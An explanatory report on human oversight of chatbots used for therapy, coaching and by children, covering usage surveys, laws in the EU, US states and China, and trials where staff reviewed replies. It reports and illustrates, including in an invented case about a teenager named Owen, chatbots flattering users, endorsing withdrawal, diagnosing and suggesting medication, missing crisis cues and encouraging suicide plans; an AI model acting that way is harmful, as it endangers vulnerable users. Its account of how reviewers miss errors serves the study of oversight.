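# Human oversight of conversational AI in psychotherapy, coaching and children's products

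## The products, their risks and what human oversight means

Human oversight of conversational AI means assigning people to monitor the conversations between an AI system and its users, and to act when something goes wrong. Conversational AI holds open-ended dialogue in text or speech. Today it usually relies on a large language model, a program that composes replies from patterns in a very large body of text. People talk to these systems about distress, personal goals and growing up, and lawmakers, clinicians and parents increasingly want people to monitor these conversations.

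### Products and users

The products fall into five types, though users often ignore the boundaries.

- Therapy chatbots offer conversation and exercises from psychotherapy to people with symptoms such as low mood or anxiety. One example is Therabot, which its researchers tested in a trial with human monitoring.
- Coaching tools help with goals, habits and decisions, and do not claim to treat an illness.
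- Companion characters play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional figure. Character.AI is a well-known platform for them.
- Children's products include chatbots inside learning apps, such as the tutor Khanmigo, and toys that talk.
- General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions on almost anything, and people use them for all the purposes above.

According to *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert answers from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the need for oversight depends partly on whether a chatbot is a therapy or something closer to a friend. If it is a therapy, a licensed clinician would prescribe it, monitor its effect and manage adverse events. Without that clinician, it resembles an over-the-counter remedy. If it is closer to a friend, the need for oversight might be much smaller, although worries about safety remain.

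General assistants fit neither description, and most children use them. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most. Even ChatGPT's version for teenagers is largely the same product. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for users aged 13 to 17.

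Estimates of how many young people talk to chatbots about their feelings run from 12% to nearly 60%. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice by autumn 2025. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In Common Sense Media's survey of March 2026, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all children of that age. The JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, surveyed more than 5,000 tweens and teens. According to Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, about as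 many of them turned to chatbots when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed as used them for schoolwork (58%).

Question wording probably explains much of the spread. Chatterjee interviewed a 15-year-old who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He fits the JED Foundation's description but might well answer no if asked whether he gets emotional support from a chatbot.

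Use is also growing. McBain and colleagues compare their 19.2% with 13.1% in an earlier survey that used slightly different wording. They date that survey to 2024, but the original report, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, gives the fieldwork dates as February and March 2025, so the rise took about nine months.

KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 16% of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. HAP's *Chatbots and health advice* reports that the share was about 28% among people under 30 and 8% among those over 50. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) covers narrower uses and found that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt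 people using them for loneliness*, found that 49% of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than to help lonely people, while 23% think they do more to help.

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. These percentages are rough because they are based on 184 respondents. Common Sense Media found that 17% of young chatbot users had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and a third of those had told a trusted adult. Oversight that relies on children to report problems will therefore miss most of those problems.

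### Three kinds of failure

A missed emergency is a message that calls for immediate help and does not get it, such as when a user discloses suicidal thoughts and the chatbot carries on without mentioning a crisis line or another person. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. Testers wrote the prompts, so the result cannot show how often this happens with real teenagers.

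This is the easiest failure for an observer to recognise, because the evidence is often in one or two messages and a trained reader can see it in moments. Finding those messages in time is harder, since explicit suicidal content appears in a very small share of conversations and some users never say outright what they mean.

Other harms build over many turns, as when a chatbot flatters the user, the user comes to depend on it, or its agreement reinforces a delusion. Alaska Public Media's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* quotes the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has seen chatbots' behaviour degrade over long use until they give advice they are not supposed to give, including about lethal means. It also mentions numerous reports of people who developed delusions after prolonged use, and the Senate testimony of parents whose teenagers died by suicide after long exchanges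 with chatbots that encouraged their plans. These individual reports are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs.

Surveys give some idea of the milder forms. Common Sense Media found that 42% of children who use AI daily would find it hard to go a month without it. The developmental psychologist Anne Maheux told Chatterjee that middle schoolers who use chatbots for companionship grow lonelier over time. She thinks this is because the chatbot solves the immediate problem and the child gets less practice at coping. Her data are preliminary, and the influence may run both ways. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes her as saying that children with worse mental health also seek out AI more.

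An observer who reads one exchange at a time will usually miss this kind of harm, because each reply can look kind and sensible. Recognizing it takes the whole history and some idea of how the user was before. Complaints will not reveal it either. Of the young people who had asked for mental health advice, 91.7% told McBain and colleagues that it was somewhat or very helpful, and the researchers suspect that flattery accounts for some of that. The clearest signs may appear outside the chat, where a parent or teacher can notice them but a reviewer at the company cannot. Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist interviewed by Alaska Public Media, lists sudden and lasting changes in mood, withdrawal from friends and family, and less engagement at school.

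The third kind of failure occurs when a chatbot steps outside its role by diagnosing a condition or advising on medication. Users ask for such answers, and one in four Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to a June 2026 Pew survey reported in Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, writing for the American Academy, would let AI give out standard information on sleep but wants significant human oversight of a definitive diagnosis. Even simple software can spot the name of a disorder or drug in a transcript, but to judge whether the reply was wrong, an observer needs clinical knowledge and a clear statement of what the product is for. A coaching tool can have such a statement, but a general assistant answers questions on almost anything, so its role has few limits.

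### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a company can't show that its oversight works just by reporting that it reviews ten thousand chats a week.

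Oversight must also be "deliberate", which means that somebody has to assign the overseer, train them and give them a place in an organisation. A mother who happens to glance at her son's phone is not overseeing his chatbot in this sense, although she could take on that role.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. They wrote partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and they worked through examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Carried over to chatbots, the layers look like this:

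- In real-time oversight, a person watches conversations as they happen and can stop, change or override a single reply. A staff member who reads a suicidal message and starts writing to the user in place of the AI (a takeover) works in this layer.
- In systemic oversight, developers or clinicians study many conversations over days or weeks and then change the system. They might find that replies grow more flattering in long chats, and retrain the model.
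- In compliance oversight, an officer checks whether the product meets its legal and contractual duties and can enforce them, for example by demanding a retraining after repeated failures to refer users to help.

The real-time layer of oversight is needed to avoid missing emergencies. Gradual harm may only become visible in the systemic layer, where someone compares this week's chats with chats from a month ago.

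Two common phrases describe how closely a person monitors the AI. "Human in the loop" means that a person checks every output, before or soon after the user sees it. "Human on the loop" means that the AI runs by itself while a person reviews selected conversations and overall performance. Usage varies, and the American Academy's contributors use "in the loop" for almost any clinical supervision.

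Arthur Kleinman, Nicholas Jacobson, Hank Greely and Robert Levenson all see reasons for human supervision now, but they disagree about how long it must last and what evidence could end it. Kleinman wants a human always present. Jacobson, who worked on the Therabot trial, would base the amount of oversight on the evidence of safety and benefit, and thinks no generative AI is ready to work alone in mental health care. Greely would drop the requirement once developers prove that a chatbot does at least as well without it. Levenson points out that people tire and lose attention, and asks for a comparison with how often human therapists fail.

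Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which requires the person to understand the situation quickly. Error detection means the overseer spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Synergy means the overseer corrects the bad replies and leaves the good ones alone, ideally so that human and AI together do better than either would separately. Unnecessary interventions, such as interrupting a chat that was calming the user down, therefore also count as failures of synergy.

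### Who can be an overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee AI effectively.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does, or at least its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access means knowing well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what the risk is, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Boredom can prevent this, and Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce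 the risk.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. If a company or clinic appoints an overseer who cannot see the relevant chats, or cannot stop them, that person may still get the blame, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control. The organisation can also influence the overseer's attention and motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and suggests that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely.

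The people who could take the role each tend to meet some conditions better than others.

- Company staff can have access to every conversation and the power to change or stop the system. They know little of the user's life, and targets for speed or growth can work against careful review.
- A treating clinician knows the client's history and can change the treatment, but sees the chats only if the client or the product shares them.
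- A coach knows the client's goals and may have no training in recognising illness.
- A parent sees sleep, moods and friendships, and can take away the device. Whether the parent learns what the child writes is another matter.
- A teacher sees changes in class and may have some control over school devices, on which 44% of children who use AI do so, according to Common Sense Media.

### An invented case

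Owen is 16 and uses a general assistant for homework. He has a linked account, which lets his mother change its settings and receive alerts. He sees a therapist about anxiety every second Thursday and has not mentioned the assistant to her.

In the first week he writes about a maths exam and a quarrel with two friends. The assistant reassures him and draws up a revision plan. In the second week he writes mostly after midnight. He says his friends would not notice if he stopped coming to practice, and the assistant agrees that they sound inconsiderate. He stops answering his friends' messages. He asks whether he has depression, and the assistant says he does and suggests a medicine. In the third week he writes that he sees no point in making plans for the summer. Two nights later he writes that everyone would have an easier time without him. He never uses the word suicide. The assistant thanks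 him for sharing and asks what he had for dinner.

By then his mother has noticed that he sleeps until noon at weekends, and his maths teacher that two assignments are missing. His therapist noted at their last session that he seemed tired. The company has a full record of what he wrote, but nobody there has read any of it.

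## What the law requires of overseers and operators

The European, American and Chinese laws on chatbots differ mostly in what they require a human to do. The EU requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can monitor and stop them. Illinois and Nevada reserve therapy for licensed professionals. California and New York require crisis referrals, which software can send without a person monitoring the conversation. China requires companies to intervene in a crisis and contact someone close to the user. None of these laws requires a person to check every reply before the user reads it.

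### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk systems only, and its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the clinic, school or company that uses it), or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do:

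- Understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions. With a therapy chatbot, this might include knowing that its replies get worse in long conversations.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without enough checking. A reviewer who has just approved two hundred sensible replies is at risk of it.
- Interpret the output correctly. If the system gives a client a risk score of 0.7, the overseer has to know what 0.7 means.
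- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties suit a system that advises a professional better than one that talks directly to a client. A doctor can disregard a suggested diagnosis, but once a client has read a chatbot's reply, the overseer can only send a correction. Stopping the system is also more complicated in a chat. If a user has just disclosed a suicide plan, an unresponsive chat is hardly a safe state, so the stop procedure would have to bring in a person or at least leave crisis contacts on the screen.

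Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It therefore does not set a response time, a number of users per overseer or a share of transcripts to read. Its only fixed staffing rule, which requires confirmation by two people, applies to remote biometric identification.

Deployers also have a duty to give overseers enough training, authority and support, according to Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, told Andrews that training does not always work, and that there is little research on how to help experienced professionals such as judges handle AI advice better.

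### Which products count as high-risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a therapy chatbot becomes high-risk mainly through medical device law. The Medical Device Regulation treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The AI Act classes an AI device as high-risk if device law also requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs that assessment, while software in the lowest risk class does not. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would therefore probably be high-risk.

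Makers of coaching apps and companion characters usually don't state a medical purpose, so medical device law doesn't cover these products, even if users discuss their depression with them. This reliance on stated purpose gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims.

TU Dresden's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025) describes a proposal to close this gap by regulating language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices. The researchers point out that a simple prompt can make a general assistant act much like a therapist. Their approach would cover products that avoid medical claims, but it would be awkward to apply to general assistants, which might offer therapy-like support in one conversation and recipes in the next.

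A product can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives emotion recognition as an example. The Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A talking toy that infers sadness from a child's voice could therefore be high-risk, while a chatbot that infers it from typed words would not be high-risk on that ground. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

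The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives its publication date as 24 July and its entry into force as 27 July. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the new dates:

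- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as emotion recognition.
- 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices and toys, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

Article 14 of the AI Act will not bind a therapy chatbot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device until August 2028. Medical device law already applies, as does the Act's rule that providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

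### Licensed professionals in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public and prohibits them from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly, to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, if this happens in a clinical or professional setting and aims to address a mental health concern. A therapy chatbot that talks to clients is therefore unlawful even if a therapist reads every reply. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it.

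The Act also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". This could hinder oversight, because software that flags suicidal messages arguably detects a mental state. The Act does not define the phrase, so a therapist who wanted such flags would need legal advice first. AI may analyse anonymised data to track clients' progress, subject to professional review, but a therapist who received an anonymous flag would not know which client to contact.

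The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so it may restrict a chatbot overseen by a therapist more than a wellness app with no clinician.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took full effect on 1 July 2025. It prohibits companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, a ban that probably doesn't cover general assistants. Companies also may not present a chatbot as a therapist or counsellor. Clinicians may use AI for administrative tasks but must independently check the accuracy of any session notes or billing records it produces. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker.

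The penalties are up to $10,000 per violation in Illinois and up to $15,000 for companies in Nevada, where clinicians face professional discipline instead.

### Crisis protocols and notices in other states

Utah allows mental health chatbots but restricts what companies do with the conversations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, companies may not sell or share users' identifiable health information. The *Utah Code* (2025) also bars them from using what someone writes to choose which advertisements to show, except advertisements for the chatbot itself. The National Law Review reports that the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks.

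Utah's law encourages human oversight through an incentive. *Utah § 58-60-118*, as published by Counsel Stack, gives a company a defence against certain legal actions if it has written, maintained and implemented a safety policy. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the policy must describe how licensed professionals took part in development and how the company regularly tests and reviews the chatbot. These conditions reward what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, but do not include having anyone watch live conversations.

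California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol and publish its details, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists in the state. Under the protocol, users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm must get a notice that refers them to a service such as a hotline. Every three hours, operators must remind minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

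From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The reports contain no personal information about users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. These counts alone will be a poor measure of safety. A company whose software misses half of all suicidal messages would report fewer referrals than a careful competitor and could appear to have fewer users in danger. The state would also need an estimate of missed cases to tell whether a low count meant poor detection or fewer users in danger.

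A second California law, AB 489, bars companies from implying that an AI's output comes from a licensed health professional (Epstein Becker Green, *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*).

New York's law on AI companions also requires operators to detect suicidal ideation, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) compares New York's law with newer ones in Oregon and Washington, which both take effect on 1 January 2027. The two newer laws cover suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. For minors, they also cover some manipulative tactics, such as a character acting abandoned when the user tries to leave.

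| State | Review by a licensed professional | Crisis protocol | Notice to the user | Regular reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI-drafted treatment plans and recommendations | No | Written notice and consent when AI is used with recorded or transcribed sessions | No |
| Nevada | AI-made session notes and billing records | No | No | No |
| Utah | No, though the optional policy covers professionals' part in development | No direct duty | The chatbot is AI | No |
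| California (SB 243) | No | Yes | The chatbot is AI, with repeated reminders for minors | Yearly from July 2027 |
| New York | No | Yes | The chatbot is a computer | No |

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate and limit the risks of their companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

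The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and, like the EU, looks mainly at a product's intended use. It leaves most low-risk wellness products alone. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the FDA had not authorised any.

### China's rules on human-like interaction

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude services such as question answering, work assistants and education, as long as these involve no such interaction.

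The December 2025 draft went further than any other law here. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. Carnegie calls this logistically complicated and cites legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

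The final rules do not mention a takeover. Article 13, in the full Japanese translation that is City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets out two responses:

1. If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the service must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
2. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening state, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the company must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Serious financial loss triggers the same duty.

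A company could argue that an automated offer of help and an automated call to the contact satisfy the second duty. Other articles make it harder to run the service with no staff. Article 9 requires content management personnel suited to the service's type, size and users. Companies must also file safety assessments when they launch a service and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments must cover how the company identifies and handles crises.

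The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone is harmed, but regulators can order a service to close. Around the deadline, the two largest Chinese AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down personas that users had built.

To address gradual harm, the rules require a prominent warning when a user shows signs of excessive dependence and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Software can deliver both. Just Security points out that the safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so regulators may see it only indirectly, for example in data on how long people use the service.

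Owen, the 16-year-old in the invented case, could go unnoticed under all these laws. His assistant would not be a medical device in Europe because it has no stated medical purpose, and Nevada's ban would not cover it because nobody specifically programmed it to give therapy. If it counts as a companion chatbot, California and New York would require a crisis referral once he expresses suicidal thoughts, but the software would have to detect them in a message that never uses the word "suicidal". In China, the company could argue that he had not shown his state clearly enough to require a call to his mother.

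### Confidentiality and notice

An overseer who is able to read a conversation also needs a legal basis for reading it and for telling anyone else.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers most health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It protects chatbot transcripts if a clinic provides the chatbot as part of care, but it doesn't cover most consumer chatbots. HIPAA allows a provider to disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety.

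The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers consumer products. It gives extra protection to health data, which probably includes messages about suicidal thoughts. A company generally needs the user's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process such data. The ground for protecting someone's life applies only when the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so a company that wants staff to read flagged chats should establish its legal basis beforehand.

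Age changes who can give permission and who can see the data:

- The US children's privacy law, COPPA, requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The parent can also review what the service has collected. Owen is 16, so COPPA gives his mother no right to his chats.
- Under the GDPR, where a service relies on consent, children can consent for themselves from 16, or from as young as 13 if their country has lowered the age. The preamble adds that a parent's consent should not be necessary for counselling services offered directly to a child.
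- China requires a guardian's consent for processing the personal information of children under 14.

Users also need to know that people may read what they write. The GDPR requires companies to tell users why they process data and who receives it. The American notices instead make clear that no human is writing the replies, and a user could easily conclude that no human is reading the messages either. According to Just Security, OpenAI says its systems and trained reviewers may notify linked parents when a teenager using ChatGPT is in acute distress. Teenagers should be able to learn this before they type, and they are unlikely to find it deep in the terms of use. Illinois law already does not count acceptance of general terms as consent to AI in recorded therapy sessions.

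**Example – An emergency contact who is part of the problem**

A 30-year-old woman uses Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. She listed her husband as her emergency contact when she registered. For several weeks, she has been telling her favourite character that her husband frightens her. One night she writes that she is going to kill herself.

Article 13 of the Chinese rules requires ByteDance to intervene and promptly contact her husband. Article 16 prohibits the company from giving her chats to a third party unless she has explicitly agreed or another law provides for it. Article 13 probably justifies calling him but does not clearly justify telling him what she wrote. An overseer could say only that she may be in danger and needs someone with her. Even that might put her at greater risk, and Article 13 contains no exception for cases where the contact is unsafe for her.

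ByteDance could reduce the conflict by explaining at registration when it will call the contact and what it will say, and by occasionally reminding users that they can name someone else.

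## Having a person check every message

Several research teams and one health insurer have had a person read every chatbot reply, although the laws above do not require it. Full checking is the strictest form of human-in-the-loop oversight and the easiest to explain to a worried parent or an ethics committee. It also takes a lot of labour, and reviewers find it harder to stay alert as the chatbot's errors become rarer.

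### Approval before sending and review soon after

Approval before sending works like this:

1. The user writes a message, and the AI drafts a reply that the user cannot see yet.
2. The draft joins a queue, together with the user's message and enough of the earlier conversation to make sense of it.
3. A reviewer approves the draft, edits it, or discards it and writes to the user directly.
4. The user receives whatever the reviewer released.

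Having a person check every message can stop a dangerous reply if the reviewer recognises the danger. A competent reviewer would not have let Owen's assistant suggest a medicine, or ask about dinner after Owen wrote that everyone would have an easier time without him.

The drawback of checking every message is that users wait longer for a reply. Alan, a French health and insurance company, runs a medical chat service in which physicians answer members' questions. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) report in *Conversational Medical AI* that physicians took a median of 4.8 minutes to reply, while Alan's chatbot, Mo, took 0.2 minutes. Approving a draft is probably quicker than writing a reply, but even a two-minute wait is long for someone in distress.

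No trial described below had a person approve messages before they were sent. The nearest equivalent is an AI draft that a clinician checks before answering a patient's electronic message. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, people were 0.13 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with a message labelled as written by a human than with one labelled as written by AI, regardless of who had written it. This gives companies a small incentive to put a reviewer's name on text that the reviewer has barely read.

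With review soon after sending, the AI replies at once and a person reads the reply within a set time. Alan's procedure for Mo is unusually detailed:

- The physician assigned to a conversation must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The harshest rating hides the message from the patient.
- A physician who hides a message must take over the conversation. Physicians can also stop Mo at any other time, and Mo never resumes after that.
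- When Mo has finished, the physician reviews the whole conversation and writes to the patient to confirm, correct or add to the advice.

Reviewing messages after they are sent adds no delay, but the patient may already have read the bad message. Patients answered Mo after a median of 1.1 minutes, so at that pace they could exchange about eleven more pairs of messages within the 15 minutes allowed for review. Mo sent only about four messages per conversation on average, so a whole conversation could end before the first review was due, although physicians may often have been quicker. Review soon after sending works best against bad advice that people act on later, such as a wrong dose for tomorrow morning. It offers little protection when someone is about to hurt themselves and the reply is cruel or encourages them to do it.

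### Trials with full checking

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained the therapy chatbot Therabot on simulated therapy sessions. For their trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, they recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They gave 106 access for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it in the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. Part of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), after four weeks depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.63 in the waiting group.

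In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn describes how clinicians and researchers reviewed Therabot's replies during a trial. If Therabot had sent something inappropriate, such as medical advice, they contacted the participant with a correction. When software detected a possible crisis, an emergency button appeared on the screen and a staff member called or texted the participant while Therabot continued the conversation. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior researcher, told Hepburn that a person who refuses those calls may still be willing to talk to the chatbot.

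Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that staff in a trial of the chatbot Therabot contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct the chatbot. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. No group used Therabot without supervision, so the trial cannot show how it would have performed alone.

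Alan tested Mo for three weeks in autumn 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,265 messages, rated 45 of them poor and hid 3. Among the 298 completed conversations, they found one with potentially dangerous inaccuracies and judged none dangerous overall. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who saw only physicians (4.58 versus 4.42 out of 5), though only about a fifth of patients gave ratings.

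Alan funded this study and employed most of the researchers. The physicians supervising Mo also gave the safety ratings, so a bad message they overlooked would count as a good one. Mo left 41% of all conversations to humans because they involved insurance, administration or signs of mental distress, so its record provides little evidence about therapy.

Two other teams had someone watch each conversation live. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) tested the counselling chatbot *VCounselor* and several comparison models with 18 people aged 20 to 25, none of whom had a diagnosed mental illness. A counsellor with three years' experience monitored each conversation throughout, but the paper does not report how often the counsellor stepped in. Some participants who used a comparison model told the researchers only afterwards that they had felt offended, which an observer could easily miss in a transcript.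 Three counsellors who later assessed the conversations judged VCounselor's verbal strategies inappropriate in 24% of cases, so passing a live safety check does not ensure that a conversation is good counselling.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used a stricter procedure for AMIE, Google's medical chatbot. Before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients described their symptoms to it while a physician watched through a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if there was:

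- an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

A physician monitored each conversation, then immediately spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. No physician had to stop a conversation. This is thorough, but it occupies a physician for the whole conversation.

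Such close monitoring is uncommon. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots and described some continuing human involvement in only seven. Staff followed all the replies of Therabot and VCounselor, while moderators of Clare and Emohaa monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content. ComPeer's researchers only stayed in contact with participants. Most of the remaining studies reported no human monitoring during use. Only two of the 21 had a formal process for recording adverse events, so most of the others could have missed harm.

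### The staff it takes

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each receive 20 replies a day, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per reply. That makes 20,000 checks and about 167 hours of reading a day. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the company needs 28 of them on duty. If the service runs all week and reviewers work five days, it has to employ about 40, before allowing for holidays and illness.

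The result depends heavily on how much people write and how carefully the reviewer reads:

| Replies per user per day | 30 seconds per check | 60 seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 hours, 7 people | 83 hours, 14 people |
| 20 | 167 hours, 28 people | 333 hours, 56 people |
| 50 | 417 hours, 70 people | 833 hours, 139 people |

Participants in the Therabot study sent fewer than five messages a day on average, so a therapy product with similar use would be near the top row. Some people talk to companion characters for hours, so those products could be near the bottom row or below it.

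Thirty seconds also gives a reviewer little time to read. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 120 words in that time, which may cover the reply but not the messages that led up to it. Without those messages, the reviewer can't tell whether a reply such as "that sounds like a good plan" is harmless, because they don't know what the plan is.

The cost per user of checking every message does not fall much as a product grows. If a million users each received 20 replies a day, almost 28,000 reviewers would need to be on duty. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale, and suggest using software to select conversations for people to review. Grow Therapy, an American therapy company, also argues against full review.

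### Why reviewers miss rare errors

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular jumps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. The task was easy, but within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double jumps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

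Reviewers of a good chatbot have an even duller task. Each of the 28 people in the example reads about 720 replies a day. If one reply in 2,100 needs correcting, as in the Therabot trial, a reviewer will see one about every three working days. It is also harder to notice than a double jump, because a harmful reply is usually as fluent and polite as the hundreds before it.

Automation bias adds to the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Users also take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. They are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. Approving messages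 before they are sent encourages anchoring because the reviewer starts from a finished draft.

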